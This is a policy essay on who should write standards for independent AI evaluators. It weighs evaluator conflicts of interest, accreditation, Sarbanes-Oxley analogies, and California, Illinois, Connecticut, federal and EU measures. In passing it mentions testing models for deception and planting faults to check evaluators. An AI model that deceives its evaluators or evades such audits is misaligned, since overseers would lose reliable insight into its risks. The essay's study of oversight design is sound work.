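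AIUC would also gain from a general demand for audits. AIUC-1 requires outside tests of an agent at least every three months. At an assumed $30,000 a test, that would cost a company $120,000 a year, which is a fair price for an agent that handles bank accounts but a lot for one that books restaurant tables. AIUC has donated to AVERI, which campaigns for more safety audits, and one of AIUC's founders, Rajiv Dattani, sits on METR's board. The same small group therefore writes a standard, sells a product based on it and pays for advocacy that could increase its sales, although this doesn't show that AIUC wrote a bad rule.

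### AEF-1 and the case for letting evaluators write rules

Evaluators wrote AEF-1, and its conditions cover their own work too. It doesn't require anyone to buy their tools or to limit assessments to the risks they study, so it gives them little advantage over other evaluators. Its conditions on access and time do help them, because a company that met those conditions would have to give evaluators more of both. The public would usually benefit as well.

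AEF-1 is weaker where it restricts evaluators themselves. Kalkar and colleagues call its guidance on financial conflicts strong, and note that it excludes people whose immediate family own shares in the assessed company. But it has no question about job offers, which is convenient for evaluators even if it was an oversight. A committee with more outsiders would have been more likely to include one.

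One good reason to let evaluators help write standards is to avoid losing assessors. If 20 out of 300 full-time assessors wrote a standard and then had to give up assessing, the field would lose about 7% of its staff. If they kept their jobs and spent one day a week on the standard, it would lose the equivalent of four full-time assessors, or just over 1%.

Evaluators also know which rules work. Someone who has seen a client replace a model halfway through a test will ask for a clause that prohibits changing the version. After the break-ins during Irregular's hacking tests, its engineers probably know better than any civil servant how a tester can wrongly believe that a network is sealed, and a committee that excluded them could repeat their mistake.

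The sensible compromise is to let evaluators propose and draft clauses but give the final decision to people who don't sell assessments. Those people would still depend on the evaluators' explanations, but they could reduce that dependence by consulting competing evaluators and by testing a draft on a real model before approving it.

### Accreditation

Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators need outside accreditation because an IVO can't credibly certify its own staff, methods or status. They would also bar the body that designates IVOs from doing evaluations, since it would otherwise compete with the organisations it supervises. This body could be private, like ABET, a nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees in the United States using published criteria, expert reviewers and an appeals procedure.

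An accreditor should approve an evaluator for particular kinds of work. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of an IVO that can assess AI tutors in classrooms but hasn't shown it can judge a model's hacking abilities. They also suggest secret tests of evaluators' skill, modelled on those in forensic laboratories. An accreditor might slip a model with planted faults into an evaluator's ordinary workload, so the evaluator couldn't save its best staff for the test.

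A suitable international standard exists for only part of the work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. It can help an accreditor judge whether a certifier is competent to check a company's procedures, but not whether an evaluator can find deception in a model.

Accreditors usually charge the firms they accredit, so they face a similar conflict of interest. Many belong to international agreements under which they inspect one another. A government could also appoint a single accreditor, which would stop evaluators from seeking out a lenient one but would leave no other accreditor to compare it with.

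### The Sarbanes-Oxley limits

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it, so it could have lost more than its audit fee by upsetting Enron.

The Act bars auditors from selling several other services to public companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and management work. They can still sell some services, such as tax advice, if a committee of the client's board approves. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

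Kalkar and colleagues would apply the same reasoning to IVOs by barring them from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. Otherwise an evaluator could exaggerate a fault to sell the repair, or overlook a fault in a safeguard its own consultants designed. Accenture's position at Anthropic would also be hard to reconcile with the rules for financial auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally doesn't treat an auditor as independent if it has a direct business relationship with the client, apart from ordinary purchases. Accenture has a business group devoted to helping customers use Claude.

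Before 2002, the accountants' professional association wrote auditing standards. Sarbanes-Oxley gave that job to the PCAOB for audits of public companies, made the board's standards subject to SEC approval, and allowed no more than two of its five members to be current or former certified accountants. Accountants can therefore contribute their knowledge to the board but can't outvote its other members. A similar body for AI could reserve two of five seats for people who have worked as evaluators.

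### Votes, publication and review dates

ANSI's one-third limit for safety committees would allow evaluators four of 12 seats. That would protect AI developers and the public from rules that served only evaluators. But developers could hold another four seats, and the two groups might agree on cheap, lenient assessments that suit both. They could then outvote the remaining four members by a simple majority. A committee could avoid this by requiring support from at least one member who represents the public.

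Publishing a draft standard lets people outside the committee object before the vote. This works best if the committee also publishes who proposed each clause and why it rejected any objections. Readers could then see, for example, whether a clause requiring a particular firm's test networks came from that firm.

Publishing a standard for free also helps outsiders find such clauses, but the standard can still require an expensive tool. When a standard requires patented technology, standards bodies usually ask the patent owner to license it on reasonable terms. An AI standard could go further and accept any tool that finds the same planted faults as the named tool.

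Review dates stop an early advantage from becoming permanent. ISO normally reviews its standards at least every five years, which could leave evaluators using a method long after models had changed. AIUC updates AIUC-1 every three months, but small companies may struggle to keep up, and a single company controls the revisions. A clause could instead expire after a year or two unless the committee votes to keep it. Its supporters would then have to justify it again with evidence from real assessments.

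### The laws so far

Governments have started to decide who counts as an evaluator, but most leave the details of testing to someone else.

| Measure | Status | Must developers use an outside evaluator? | Who writes the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026, with criteria due by January 2028 | No | A state agency, after consulting working groups |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026, with registration required from January 2029 | No, but auditors of legal compliance must register | Mainly existing industry and professional bodies |
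| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026, with audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | The state sets the subjects, and developers write their own safety frameworks |
| Connecticut IVO pilot | Enacted May 2026 | No | The state |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, every six months for very large frontier developers | A federal testing centre |
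| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Usually, if they sign it | Independent experts, after public consultation |

#### California

Under SB 813, an evaluator can apply to the Government Operations Agency for designation as an IVO. The agency must consider the evaluator's expertise and its independence from the company it assesses. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) also requires the agency to consider any operational or management dependence on the company. It lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" from the company, but payment can't depend on the result.

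The agency writes the criteria for becoming an IVO, but applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so a small evaluator can try a new approach. Under this arrangement, an evaluator can't force rivals to buy its tool, but it could propose a method that is cheap to run and easy to pass. The agency would need enough technical staff to recognize such a method.

The working groups that advise the agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These companies may object to clauses that favour their rivals, but they share an interest in rules that cost them little. The law doesn't guarantee consumer groups a place, although the agency can consult them. The agency must publish its criteria and review them regularly, but there is no fixed date for a review.

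Earlier drafts gave the state a larger role. A version described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included a state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard". Legislators removed the commission and the state-written standards on 24 August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still considered a California framework for IVOs premature. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an older draft would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when it caused harm. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over such harm but doesn't decide the case.

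SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author. Its companion, AB 1405, has tighter rules on conflicts of interest. From 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls a company uses to comply with California AI law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) prohibits them from assessing their own work or negotiating for a job with the company during an audit. Anyone who worked on the subject of the audit as a company employee in the previous 12 months can't take part either.

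AB 1405 applies only to audits of legal compliance, so its ban on job talks would have covered the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic only if METR's assessment had been such an audit. Legislators also dropped a rule that would have stopped auditors from joining a company for a year after auditing it. An auditor who hopes to work for the company can therefore start talks the day after finishing the report, and so still has a reason to please the company during the audit.

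AB 1405 allows an auditor to sell advice to a company it has assessed, unless the relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. If the auditor designs a safeguard, it can't audit that safeguard the following year. It might then prefer the more profitable consulting work, and the company would have to find another auditor.

AB 1405 has a separate rule for licensed accountants, whom the state treats as meeting the bill's independence requirements if they follow their profession's own standards when they perform the audit. Those standards are detailed, and regulators can punish accountants who break them. But the profession helps write them, and firms such as PwC and Deloitte will have an easier start than an evaluator that must prepare new procedures.

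Registration fees can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the system. If that cost were $1 million a year and 50 auditors shared it equally, each would pay $20,000. PwC could easily afford that, but a two-person evaluator might decide not to register. Even so, Werner reports in *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (2025) that BABL AI, a specialist AI auditing company, strongly backed an early draft of the law. BABL AI may have wanted better audits, and it could also expect official registration to make its service easier to sell.

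According to Jefferson Public Radio, Governor Gavin Newsom's expert group was due to report in November on embedded evaluators and on whether California should set standards for an adequate AI audit. A standard for audits would restore some of what legislators took out of SB 813. It would also raise the question of who should write it, since many of the available experts work for evaluators or AI companies.

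#### Illinois

Illinois is the only one of these states that requires independent audits of developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

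The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't define "financial interest". If the term means only shares or loans, Accenture's work promoting Claude might not disqualify it from auditing Anthropic. If it includes other income that depends on the client's success, that work could be a serious obstacle. A court or the state's attorney general may have to decide.

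The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but nobody has an equivalent for the safety of frontier models. Auditors will therefore have to help decide what the phrase means in practice. An audit firm that published the first detailed method could make that method the norm, even if it suited the firm better than the public.

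Developers also write much of what the auditor checks. Each must publish a framework explaining how it measures and reduces catastrophic risks, and the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, including by following that framework. Suppose one developer promises to add safeguards when a model can complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and another promises to add them at 60%. Both could receive a clean audit for keeping their promises, although the second accepts far more risk.

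The Act is stronger on evidence. Developers must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require them to read these on site and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. This would prevent a developer from hiding a critical report after receiving it, but a developer that dismissed its auditor before the work was finished might have nothing to publish.

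#### Connecticut

The Connecticut General Assembly set up the state's pilot in *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems. The state sets the standards for these assessments, so evaluators have less control over the criteria than they do in California. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives companies a reason to volunteer and perhaps to look for a lenient assessor.

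A research institute will evaluate the pilot and make recommendations, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Legislators will therefore have an outside review before they decide whether to expand the pilot.

#### Congress, the White House and the EU

The FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments by IVOs licensed through the US Department of Commerce. The department's testing centre, CAISI, would develop the evaluation frameworks and standards. The bill has bipartisan support, and Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September. Congress had not passed it when Kalkar and colleagues reviewed the legislation in the autumn.

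CAISI also tests models. If it wrote the standards for IVOs, it could favour its own methods as a private evaluator could, though it wouldn't profit from them. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would combine even more roles by having CAISI license IVOs. It would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. An IVO that missed a dangerous fault through carelessness could lose its licence but wouldn't have to compensate the victims.

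The voluntary White House accord is much weaker than these proposals. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But it doesn't create a licence that an unsuitable auditor could lose. Kalkar and colleagues worry that such self-regulation "risks cheapening IVOs", because readers may not know whether an "independent" report came from a supervised assessor or one a company picked for itself.

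The European Commission appointed independent experts, rather than AI companies, to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Around 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. AI developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, which gave them more opportunity to explain their objections than most participants had. Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Those that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others must show this in another way.

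For the riskiest models, the code generally requires signatories to use qualified outside evaluators in addition to their own tests. It makes exceptions for a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could exploit it by offering evaluators unattractive terms.

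The code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out this omission and reports no consensus on what those methods are. Someone will have to define them, and the people best able to do so often have their own method to promote. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that develops risk models. They are open about the unsolved problems, but a regulator should still consult other experts before adopting anyone's model as the state of the art.

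### Scholl and Freedman on licensed evaluators

Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, thinks licensed evaluators (IVOs) can separate technical questions from political ones. As Scholl summarises the proposal, the government would set the outcomes AI systems must achieve, and IVOs would work out how to test for them. Developers could choose to take part in return for some protection from lawsuits. IVOs would compete to develop better tests, and the government could take away an IVO's licence if the systems it approved failed to meet the standard.

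This plan has an important advantage over letting evaluators write the whole standard: elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable. It also avoids writing a test into law that researchers may improve a few months later. The same experts could serve many developers, and a government wouldn't have to hire them all.

Scholl, by contrast, expects an IVO that does more than the minimum to lose clients to one that doesn't, because a developer that must pass a test wants the result quickly and cheaply. Customers might not correct this, because some would prefer a system with more features and fewer restrictions, especially if other people would bear most of the harm. He also doubts that expert findings can stay out of politics, and points out that evidence of vaccines' safety hasn't protected them from political attacks.

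Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the most lenient IVO. But Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition meant to improve the tests, since an evaluator with a better method would get no more work than the others. He is right about a simple lottery, but a different design could, for example, give more work to evaluators that find more planted faults. Suppose five IVOs each start with 20% of the assignments. If the best one received 30% the following year and the worst only 10%, they would have a reason to improve even though no client could choose between them.

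Freedman's organisation, Fathom, helped to shape the California law. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names it as the bill's source, which in California means the group that proposed it. Fathom also paid for the opinion research that Kalkar and colleagues cite, which found that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. People's views of an unfamiliar idea can depend heavily on how a survey describes it, so a poll by an organisation without a position on the bill would be more convincing.

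SB 813 avoids one of the dangers Scholl identifies, because a passing result doesn't create a legal presumption in the developer's favour. Developers therefore gain less from a lenient report than they would have under the earlier draft. But they can still choose their evaluator, and the agency doesn't have to repeat any of the evaluator's tests. An IVO must describe its methods and any changes in its funding in its annual report to the state, but it doesn't have to disclose how many systems it passed or failed. The agency can suspend an IVO for poor conduct, but it may not find out about a lenient assessment unless someone complains or the system causes harm.

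Connecticut could collect better evidence by running a small experiment with planted faults during its pilot. Scholl's concern would look justified if the state's approved IVOs reported fewer faults when the developer chose and paid them than when the state did. If they reported as many either way, Freedman would have a stronger case for letting developers choose. The result would be uncertain with only five IVOs, but more relevant than another comparison with credit ratings.
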